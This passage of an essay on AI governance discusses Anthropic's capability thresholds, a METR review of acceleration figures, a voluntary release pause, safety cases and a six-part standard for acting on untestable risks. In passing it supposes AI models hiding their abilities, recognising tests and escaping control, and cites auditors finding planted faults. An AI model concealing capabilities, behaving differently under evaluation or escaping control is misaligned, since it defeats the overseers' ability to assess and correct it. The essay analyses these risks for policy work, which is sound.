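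Numerical triggers are also hard to apply when measurements are imprecise. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when the use of AI in AI research doubles the rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a review of the company's figures by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, which no measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish from 2. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

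In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Allowing expectations to count makes sense, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But Anthropic kept some of its forecasts confidential, so outsiders cannot fully assess the decision.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up. In April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it remained free to pause even when its policy did not require it. A company that pauses voluntarily should say which results would end the pause. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether it resumed because the danger had fallen or because a rival had caught up.

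### Safety cases

If nobody can define a good trigger in advance, a regulator can ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator bears the burden of proof but can choose the evidence.

Anthropic now recommends something similar for the whole AI industry. Its *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned AI into eight numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This makes the argument easier to criticise, because a reader can dispute one claim without rejecting the rest. But if a model could hide its abilities,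 several of the claims might fail together.

Evidence can also change the conclusion. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The labels would be more useful with numbers, since readers cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

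The greatest weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A regulator should therefore have someone outside the company look for flaws in the safety case.

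### A common standard

These proposals can be combined into one standard for acting on a claim that nobody can test before a decision is due. Anyone who wants others to act should supply:

1. a mechanism by which the harm would happen
2. a date for the harm, or an early sign that should appear before it
3. a result that would lower their concern
4. evidence in proportion to the cost of the measure and how hard it is to reverse
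5. equally good evidence for claims about what the measure would achieve and cost
6. a date for reviewing the measure.

The same demands apply to someone who wants to repeal or prevent a rule, because that is also a decision about an uncertain future.

The mechanism does not have to be complete to justify action. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned most uses of these gases in spray cans in 1978. After scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, much of the damage turned out to come from reactions on icy clouds, which the original theory had not included. The theory was still good enough to justify banning the gases in spray cans, where substitutes were readily available.

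If a dangerous AI system could hide its abilities, supporters of a rule may have no early sign to cite. They can instead cite how often auditors detect planted faults. If no result would lower someone's concern, their warning can support cheap precautions that are useful anyway, but not costly or permanent measures.

The table applies the standard to four measures, using what people knew when they had to decide.

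| | Limiting greenhouse gases from US vehicles (2009) | Vaccinating all Americans against swine flu (1976) | Invading Iraq (2003) | Requiring outside tests and incident reports from large AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The gases trap heat | The virus spreads as in 1918 | Iraq uses hidden weapons or gives them to terrorists | AI helps attackers or escapes control |
| Date or early sign | Measured warming, year by year | A second outbreak | Weapons or materials that inspectors could find | Dangerous test results and incidents |
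| What would lower concern | Much less warming than the models implied | Months without another outbreak | Repeated searches that found nothing | Few serious incidents, and auditors who reliably find planted faults |
| Evidence compared with cost and reversibility | Strong evidence for a costly rule that officials could revise | One outbreak, for injections nobody could undo | Disputed intelligence, for a war nobody could undo | Limited evidence for a fairly cheap rule that legislators could repeal |
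| Claims about the measure itself | Officials should compare the cost with the warming avoided | Officials gave too little weight to a false alarm | Officials predicted a cost of under $50 billion, and the war cost about $800 billion | Both sides should estimate staff time and delays |
| Review date | When setting limits for later model years | Before the first injection | After the months that inspectors requested | Two years after the rule begins, for example |
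| Result | Act | Make the vaccine, but wait to inject it | Continue inspections and do not invade | Act |

The AI rule meets the standard with weaker evidence than the climate rule because it imposes a smaller burden and would itself produce evidence. But if each test delayed every release by a year, for example, its supporters would need a much stronger case.

The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence meets these standards less well, because its supporters would still need to say what evidence could justify lifting it and when governments would review it. A pause with a fixed length would be easier to justify. If a one-year pause cost $500 billion and removed a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, it would be worthwhile if the probability of that loss were above 5%. The worried group in the 2023 study would then support the pause and the sceptics would oppose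 it, and neither would be making a selective demand for falsifiability.

A federal law that stopped states from regulating AI would have to meet the same standard. Its supporters often predict that conflicting state rules would cripple developers. They should say which costs they expect and by when, what figure would change their minds, and when Congress would reconsider the law.

People who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about values. A 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born gets a far larger number from the same evidence. Another person may give more weight to patients who need a cure within five years. People also differ over how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed harm, and over whether a company may impose a small risk on strangers who never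 agreed to it.

The standard cannot settle these questions, but it requires people to answer them consistently. Someone who counts future generations when arguing for AI rules should also count them when discussing nuclear weapons, and someone who gives priority to today's patients should still do so when a safety rule would protect those patients.
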